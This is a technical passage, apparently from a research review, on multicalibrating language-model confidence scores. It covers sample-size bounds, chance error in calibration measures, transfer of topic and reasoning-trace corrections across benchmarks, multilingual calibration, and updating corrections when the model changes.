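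A rough count suggests that the extra factor comes from the number of score levels. Scores accurate to within ε need about 1/ε levels, and estimating the accuracy at each level takes about 1/ε² cases. Plain calibration needs only one level, because a constant score equal to the overall accuracy is calibrated.

If the number of groups is fixed, multicalibration also takes only about 1/ε² cases, because an algorithm can estimate one constant score for each combination of groups. But 39 overlapping groups allow 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) combinations. Far fewer occur in practice, so it is unclear which of the two rates better describes 39 topics and a few thousand labels.

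Both rates assume the best possible algorithm. Futami and Ishida studied an iterative method that, like IGHB, uses the same answers in every round. With C groups and W score levels, they prove that a sample of the order of

ln(2CW) / ε⁴

is enough, which matches the rate for earlier methods. The method makes at most about 4/ε² corrections, and each time it chooses one of CW cells and a direction, up or down. The estimates have to be reliable for every sequence of choices it might make. The logarithm of the number of possible sequences grows as 1/ε², and estimating an average to within ε contributes another factor of 1/ε².

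According to this formula, adding groups requires little extra data. Going from 390 cells to 3,900 raises the logarithm from 6.7 to 9.0, about a third. But ε limits a cell's average error multiplied by the cell's share of all the answers. An average MMLU cell contains 0.39% of the answers, so a gap of 10 points in such a cell counts as only 0.00039. With ε = 0.00039, the formula gives a required sample of about 300 trillion answers. Bounds like this describe how the need for data grows, but they are useless for choosing the size of a calibration set.

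Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad, Meta's boosting method, on datasets with between 11,079 and 3.2 million people. It reduced the multicalibration error by 93% on one of the two largest, an employment task, but by only 3% and 4% on the two smallest. The difference is probably partly due to the amount of data, but the smallest dataset also had little detectable error to begin with, and the measure rises with sample size even when the underlying error stays the same. By default, MCGrad requires at least 160 cases in each leaf, the smallest region it can correct. A topic that makes up 3.9% of a 5,000-answer calibration set has 195 answers, too few to split into two leaves.

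Detommaso and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may also explain why plain histogram binning (HB) beat IGLB on OpenBookQA, a small dataset.

### Chance error in the measured gASCE

A shortage of data also affects the tests. Suppose a score is exactly right, and nᵥ of a group's n test answers have the score v. Their observed accuracy will still differ from v by chance, and the squared gap will be v(1 − v)/nᵥ on average. In the gASCE, this score level has a weight of nᵥ/n, so it contributes v(1 − v)/n. Over K occupied levels, the expected gASCE of a perfectly calibrated score is therefore

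K × (average label variance) / n.

The average MMLU topic had about 161 of the 4,126 test answers, and Fedorova and colleagues measured gASCE with ten bins. The label variance was roughly 0.11, judging by the lowest Brier scores. With all ten bins occupied, chance alone would produce a gASCE of

10 × 0.11 / 161 = 0.007.

The measured means were 0.008 with topic groups, and 0.010 with trace groups or with both. The 0.007 figure is a rough estimate from published averages. Fedorova and colleagues do not report it, and they mention no correction for this effect. Empty bins would lower the estimate, while thinly filled bins in the middle of the scale, where the variance reaches 0.25, would raise it. Unequal topic sizes do not affect it, because the published mean weights each topic by its size.

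The same calculation gives an estimated chance error of about 0.011 for MMLU-Pro, 0.010 for TriviaQA and 0.006 for PopQA, if their topics overlap as much as those of MMLU. With both kinds of group, the measured means were 0.014, 0.014 and 0.012. Most of the remaining error on the first two sets, and about half of it on PopQA, may therefore be due to chance. On MMLU, a gASCE of 0.010 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 points, but subtracting the estimated chance error of 0.007 leaves a gap of about 5 points.

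Small differences between methods mean little at this level. For example, the rise from 0.008 to 0.010 on MMLU does not show that adding the traces made calibration within topics worse. The standard errors of 0.001 don't settle the question, because they come from a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on random resamples of the test answers. A bootstrap standard error measures how much the result varies, but not how much chance has inflated it.

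Chance also inflates the measured error more for methods whose scores spread over more bins. HB's scores on MMLU typically stayed within about 5 points of the overall accuracy, so they probably filled only a few bins. With four bins and a variance of 0.14, chance would account for only 0.0035 of HB's measured error of 0.011. The topic groups may therefore have improved calibration by more than the published means show. On PopQA, the fall from 0.041 with HB to 0.009 with topic groups is far too large to be due to chance.

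The figures for the worst topic are the least reliable. Fedorova and colleagues included topics with as little as 1% of the calibration set, which would be about 41 test answers on MMLU. For a topic that small, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an expected gASCE of 0.027 with ten occupied bins. The measured values for the worst MMLU topic were between 0.029 and 0.031 for the three sets of groups, so chance alone could explain them.

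The tester can remove most of this bias by subtracting q̂(1 − q̂)/(nᵥ − 1), where q̂ is the observed accuracy, from the squared gap in each bin with at least two answers. The tester can also estimate the gASCE to expect from a perfectly calibrated score by drawing artificial labels from the scores many times, calculating the gASCE each time, and averaging the results.

### A measure without bins

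Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that needs no bins and takes chance into account. It sorts a group's n answers by score and looks for the range of scores with the largest total error:

D = max over ranges of |Σ (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ))| / n,

where the sum covers the answers whose scores fall in the range. This is the Kuiper statistic. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the total error over the whole group, divided by n, has a standard deviation of

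σ = √( Σ f(xᵢ)(1 − f(xᵢ)) ) / n,

and D is on average at most about 1.6σ.

Suppose two topics, one with 161 answers and the other with 41, both have D = 0.10 and a label variance of 0.11. Their values of σ are 0.026 and 0.052, so D is 3.8σ for the larger topic, which is strong evidence of miscalibration, but 1.9σ for the smaller one, which is little evidence. The overall measure is the largest D/σ of any group, multiplied by the σ of the whole dataset to put it back on a scale from 0 to 1.

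Guy and colleagues used survey data from 134,094 Californian households to test the effect of dividing by σ. A model predicted whether each household had a tablet computer, and they corrected its scores with isotonic regression, a plain calibration method. The error over all households fell from 0.057 to 0.004, and the new measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the division by σ, the worst group's error rose from 0.41 to 0.53, although calibration had not become worse. This unweighted error was large in all 72 combinations of model, calibration method and prediction task, and Guy and colleagues call it completely useless.

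Because it divides by σ, the new measure gives less weight to errors in small groups, even when those errors are real, so a large group with a modest error can hide a small one with a serious error. A provider that promises calibrated scores for medical questions should therefore also examine D for that group separately, along with its σ. Guy and colleagues consider the measure most informative when calibration is already fairly good. Errors that alternate between too high and too low at neighbouring scores can also cancel within a range, as they can in IGLB's one-sided ranges.

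### Labels and computation

Fitting, validating and testing the corrections each require a separate labelled sample. The sample used to build the groups needs labels only if the groups include text features such as trace length.

Unlike benchmarks, a provider's own questions usually have no answer key. If a person needs three minutes to check an answer, labelling the 14,400 answers in the earlier calculation takes 720 hours, and labelling a test set of 4,126 takes another 206. A provider can reduce the number of labels it needs by including the validation sample when it refits, as MCGrad does.

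Trace groups also increase the computation needed to score each new answer, because an annotator has to read the trace. Gemma4-31B, the main annotator, has almost four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so reading one of Qwen3-8B's traces could take more computation than writing it. Reading is still faster, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. The added computation would be relatively smaller for a provider that used a small annotator to check a much larger model.

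Applying the correction takes little time by comparison. With 1,000 groups, Tax and colleagues measured about 20 microseconds per prediction for MCGrad, 1.3 milliseconds for a related boosting method and 5 milliseconds for the original multicalibration algorithm.

### Correcting with incomplete labels

Futami and Ishida offer a way to reduce the cost of labels. One of their methods needs a sample of cases known to be positive (here, correct answers), an unlabelled sample and the overall share of positive cases, π. For any cell, the average error multiplied by the cell's share of the answers is

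π · P(cell | correct) − E[f(X) · 1(X in cell)].

The known correct answers supply the probability in the first term and the unlabelled answers supply the second term, so nobody has to identify wrong answers. Suppose 80% of all answers are correct, and a cell of citations contains 5% of the known correct answers and 6% of the unlabelled answers, with an average score of 0.75. Correct citations in this cell then make up 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of all answers, so the accuracy in the cell is 4/6, or 67%, and the average score is 8 points too high.

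The method needs a value for π, and an error in that value affects every cell. If the provider believed that 85% of answers were correct, its estimate for the citations would be 71%. The known correct answers must also be a random sample of all correct answers. Answers that exactly match an answer key may not be a random sample, though they are a convenient source because a match is nearly always correct and a failed match may only mean an unlisted alias. If exact matching misses more correct answers about people than about dates, the estimated accuracy for people will still be too low.

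Another of their methods uses two unlabelled samples with different known shares of correct answers. It assumes that correct answers have the same distribution in both samples, and that wrong answers do too. Taking one sample from a strong model and the other from a weak model would probably violate this assumption, because two language models tend to fail on different questions.

Futami and Ishida tested these methods on tables of data about people, photographs of faces and online comments. In the tabular tests, the error estimated from either kind of incomplete data was usually close to the error calculated from full labels. A third method, which requires the probability of a positive label for each positive case, was less reliable, probably because a separate model had to estimate those probabilities. That method would be of little use for language models, because the probability of correctness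 is what the provider wants to know. Corrections fitted on incomplete data could also improve models trained on full labels. The experiments did not include language model answers. The methods also reduce only the work of labelling, since the required number of answers still grows with precision at the same rate.

### The size of the models tested

Detommaso and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, Fedorova and colleagues tested one with 8 billion, and the code experiments used models with up to about 30 billion. All of these models are open. Leading commercial systems are much more capable, so the measured gains may not carry over to them.

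The more accurate a model is, the more answers a calibration set needs to include the same number of mistakes. If a model is right on 98% of questions, a set of 5,000 answers contains only 100 mistakes, and a topic with 3.9% of the answers contains about four, which is too few to show whether mistakes are concentrated at certain scores or in certain kinds of trace. There is also less to gain, because a constant score of 0.98 already has a Brier score of 0.0196. The groups would be more useful on questions that such a model still often gets wrong, but the provider would have to collect and label enough of them.

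Larger models may also start with better scores. Kadavath and colleagues, cited by Fedorova and colleagues, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the large ones' token probabilities were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. That result is for average calibration and doesn't show how large the errors would be within topics or trace groups.

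## When the questions or the model change

Every guarantee for corrected scores assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A corrected score is the accuracy an algorithm measured in some set of answers, so it stays right only while new answers that fall in that set are correct equally often. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantees do not hold for adversarial prompts, which are written to make a system fail.

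Multicalibrated scores remain calibrated under some changes in what people ask. In the example of capitals and citations, the blanket score of 0.80 was calibrated only because half of the questions came from each topic. If citations rise to three quarters of the questions, accuracy falls to 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 72.5%, and the blanket score is 7.5 points too high. The multicalibrated scores of 0.95 and 0.65 still match the accuracy on each topic.

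More generally, let w(x) be the factor by which a pair x becomes more or less common. If w(x) = Σ c_g g(x) for some numbers c_g, the total error at a score v under the new frequencies is

E[w(X)(Y − f(X)) · 1(f(X) = v)] = Σ_g c_g · E[g(X)(Y − f(X)) · 1(f(X) = v)] = 0,

because multicalibration makes every term of the sum zero. The score therefore stays calibrated when whole groups become more or less common.

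A multicalibrated score can become miscalibrated when accuracy changes among answers that share a group and a score. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.90 in some group are right 90% of the time. An attacker who works out which questions produce the wrong 10% can ask only those, and every answer with that score is then wrong. A shift to a new kind of question can accidentally have a similar but milder effect.

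### Twelve transfers between benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues measured how much worse the corrections work on new questions. They used one benchmark to build the groups and to fit and validate the corrections, then tested the result, without changing anything, on held-out answers from another benchmark. Their four benchmarks allow twelve such transfers. Qwen3-8B wrote all the answers, and the initial score was always its True/False score. They assigned new questions to the old topics by running their embeddings through the first benchmark's PCA and Gaussian mixture and applying its thresholds. They kept the same ten questions about the reasoning trace.

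The table gives the Brier scores, with HB as the plain baseline.

| Tested on | Fitted on | Raw | HB | Topics | Traces | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.2329 | 0.1418 | 0.1416 | 0.1177 | 0.1187 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.2329 | 0.1950 | 0.1854 | 0.1284 | 0.1303 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.2329 | 0.4385 | 0.4322 | 0.2399 | 0.2688 |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.3591 | 0.1872 | 0.1714 | 0.1473 | 0.1465 |
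| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.3591 | 0.2553 | 0.2459 | 0.1637 | 0.1684 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.3591 | 0.4613 | 0.4586 | 0.3231 | 0.3371 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.2940 | 0.2590 | 0.2721 | 0.1835 | 0.1896 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.2940 | 0.2466 | 0.2449 | 0.1736 | 0.1758 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.2940 | 0.3189 | 0.2708 | 0.2082 | 0.2118 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.3822 | 0.4635 | 0.4680 | 0.2447 | 0.2591 |
| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.3822 | 0.4373 | 0.3655 | 0.2030 | 0.2042 |
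| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.3822 | 0.2422 | 0.2195 | 0.1589 | 0.1693 |

Averaged over the twelve transfers, the Brier score was 0.317 for the raw scores, 0.304 with HB, 0.290 with topics, 0.198 with both kinds of group and 0.191 with traces alone. Trace corrections kept much of their benefit on new questions, but topic corrections lost most of theirs. Both kinds of group together beat topics alone in all twelve transfers. Traces alone beat the combination in eleven, but the difference was less than 0.004 in half of the transfers. That is about the size of the standard errors when the corrections are tested on the benchmark they were fitted on.

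The corrections from PopQA did the most harm. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of the PopQA questions correctly, so corrections fitted there lower most scores, but it answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly. On MMLU, these corrections worsened the Brier score from 0.2329 for the raw scores to 0.2399 with trace groups, 0.2688 with both kinds of group and 0.4322 with topic groups. Within the MMLU topics, the typical gap between score and accuracy was 33 points for the raw scores, 36 points with trace groups and 56 points with topic groups.

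Raw scores are a weak baseline, however. A provider that moves to new questions could instead label 100 of the new answers and use that sample's accuracy as the confidence score for every answer. Sampling error would make the Brier score only about 0.002 worse than if every answer were given the true accuracy. Transferred trace corrections beat a constant score equal to the true accuracy in eight of the twelve cases, and corrections using the combined groups beat it in seven. Topic corrections beat it only once, when transferred from MMLU to the closely related MMLU-Pro.

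### Why traces carry over better

The topics in one benchmark may not appear in another. The method still assigns each new question to at least one old topic, even if none fits. A chemistry question from MMLU therefore gets the correction for a group of PopQA questions unrelated to chemistry.

Fedorova and colleagues' explanation is that a question about the trace, such as whether it expresses doubt about the answer, means the same thing on every benchmark. In their safety example, chemistry prompts may be much riskier in a discussion of home projects than in a trivia game, but a trace that describes how the answer could cause harm is a warning sign in both.

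Even if the meaning stays the same, the accuracy that goes with it can change. Let q be the model's overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a doubtful trace is correct are

q/(1 − q) × P(doubt | correct) / P(doubt | wrong).

The second factor measures how strongly doubt signals a mistake, and it may be similar across benchmarks. The first factor is 0.27 on PopQA and 4.98 on MMLU. If only the first factor changed, answers showing the same doubt would be right 50% of the time on PopQA and 95% of the time on MMLU. This would explain why even trace corrections failed when going from PopQA to MMLU.

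It also suggests that a provider could repair the scores by estimating accuracy on the new questions from a small labelled sample and adding the same constant to the log-odds of every score. Fedorova and colleagues did not try this, and it would not help if doubt predicts errors less well on the new questions.

Results from one model and four benchmarks cannot establish that trace groups carry over in general. Qwen3-8B wrote every trace, so a link between how it expresses doubt and when it is wrong could be specific to that model. The benchmarks all ask questions with short answers that a program can check against a key, so the results are weak evidence about medical advice or long conversations. The twelve transfers are also not independent tests, because they reuse four test samples and four sets of fitted corrections.

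### Questions in other languages

A change of language can alter both a model's accuracy and its confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models in over 100 languages. One benchmark was a human translation of MMLU, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. Confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option. The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

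| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 46.1% | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 0.62 |
| Korean | 42.5% | 31.2% | 0.63 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 0.61 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 0.58 |

The model's confidence was about right on average in English, but 19 points too low in Japanese and slightly too high in Yoruba. A correction fitted on English answers would leave the Japanese error in place. The pattern also depends on the model, since another model, Aya, was overconfident in all the languages.

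Zhou and colleagues summarise the difference with the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over bands of confidence. For Llama they report 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. That average is probably too high. It includes 41.9% for Chinese, but the error cannot exceed the mean absolute difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For Chinese that difference is about 36%, calculated from their figures for accuracy and for the mean confidence of right and wrong answers. They may have weighted every band equally, regardless of how many answers it held. The gap between accuracy and mean confidence was 2.5 points in English and averaged 7 points in the other languages. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a language cancel out in this measure, so the true difference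 between English and the other languages may well be larger.

They also tried to correct the scores. A single temperature, which stretches or compresses all the scores alike, lowered Llama's Brier score only from 0.2303 to 0.2259 across the languages. A model processes text in successive layers, and they found that for most languages other than English, some late layers gave better calibrated probabilities than the last one. Averaging over such layers, still with one temperature for all languages, lowered the Brier score to 0.2001. Choosing the layers and temperature separately for each language lowered it only slightly more, to 0.1973. Most of the improvement in Brier score therefore came from a better initial score, although the reported calibration error fell much more when the researchers treated each language separately.

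These corrections treat languages as non-overlapping groups. The main experiments did not test multicalibration, which could correct for language and topic together. Language would be an easy group to add, because a program can usually identify it before the model answers, but the calibration set would need labelled answers in every language that matters.

### Replacing the model

Further training can change a model's confidence even when the questions stay the same. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests with good replies. They then ran two multiple-choice tests, one in 29 languages and one in 42. In the 42-language test, one round of tuning raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its expected calibration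 error also rose, from 0.051 to 0.317. The two larger models' calibration error rose by at most 0.05. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

Label smoothing, which changes the training targets to discourage extreme probabilities, kept Gemma2-2B's error at 0.044, but only someone who trains the model can use it. Huang and colleagues did not test multicalibration in their main experiments.

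Gemma2-2B had little average error before tuning, so a correction fitted then would probably have left most of the new overconfidence in place. Switching to a completely new model creates a bigger problem, because all the correctness labels are for the old model's answers. If the old model was right on 60% of the answers in some cell and the new one is right on 85%, the corrected score is 25 points too low.

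When the model changes, the provider can keep the questions, any answer key and, if they do not depend on the initial score, the topic clusters. It must compute new initial scores and traces and refit the corrections. With an answer key, a program can label the new answers immediately. Without one, a person must check every answer except those that exactly match the old model's. The provider cannot fit the corrections on the matching answers alone, because two models probably agree more often on questions that both get right.

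Qwen3-8B answered all the questions in the twelve transfers, so they do not measure how well trace groups work after a change of model. Expressions of doubt may appear more often, or in different places, in a new model's traces, so answers with the same annotation could have a different accuracy.

### Keeping the scores up to date

Online multicalibration revises the corrections as new labelled answers arrive, instead of fitting them once. Fedorova and colleagues suggested it for providers that collect prompts and answers over time, but did not test it on language model answers. Online multicalibration could adapt to gradual changes, but slowly in small cells. An average MMLU cell contains 0.39% of the answers, so about 25,600 new labelled answers would be needed to add 100 to that cell. Online methods also need a source of labels, and users' reactions may be unreliable.

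A second language model could supply the labels by judging the answers, but Fedorova and colleagues did not test this. Liu and Wu fitted group-based corrections to labels from models, as did Manggala and colleagues, but neither team did so to adjust for a change in the questions or the answering model.

When the questions or the model change, a judge's errors that used to cancel out can start to bias the scores. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. When the answering model is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 80% of its answers, so the two kinds of error cancel. If accuracy falls to 50% on new questions, the judge accepts 57.5%, and the corrected scores will be 7.5 points too high on average. A small sample of human labels from the new questions would reveal this bias.

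The third remedy needs no labels for the new questions. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a separate model to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict how confidence relates to accuracy on questions of that kind. The first few questions in a user's session could serve as the sample.

The recalibration model predicts a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers with confidence above each threshold. Suppose 60 answers have confidence above 0.5, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. Of those 60, 20 have confidence above 0.8, and 19 of them (95%) are correct. Then 29 of the 40 answers between the two thresholds are correct, so their corrected score is 29/40 = 0.725.

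Li and colleagues trained the method on 20,000 artificial sets of questions, built by mixing labelled domains in different proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. The loss penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates. For answers from PaLM 2, a large, older Google model, the method lowered the expected calibration error on new mixtures of MMLU subjects from 0.063 to 0.053. Fitting a temperature to the labels of the same 20 questions raised the error to 0.079, because 20 answers are too few. The raw scores still had the lower error on 38% of the mixtures.

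The MMLU mixtures contained only subjects that the recalibration model had been trained on. A harder test used XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Li and colleagues kept 10 of its 150 domains out of the training data. They used the predicted curves to choose confidence thresholds above which at least 90% of answers should be correct. The thresholds met this target on 74% of the new mixtures, compared with 63% for a single curve averaged over all the training data. But each domain is one genre of text in one language, so the training data probably included the held-out genres in other languages.

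All these tests used multiple-choice or classification questions, so they do not cover free-text answers. The method corrects average calibration across a whole set of questions, without guarantees for overlapping groups within it. The recalibration model learns from one language model's labelled answers, so a provider that replaces that language model has to collect new labels and retrain the recalibration model.
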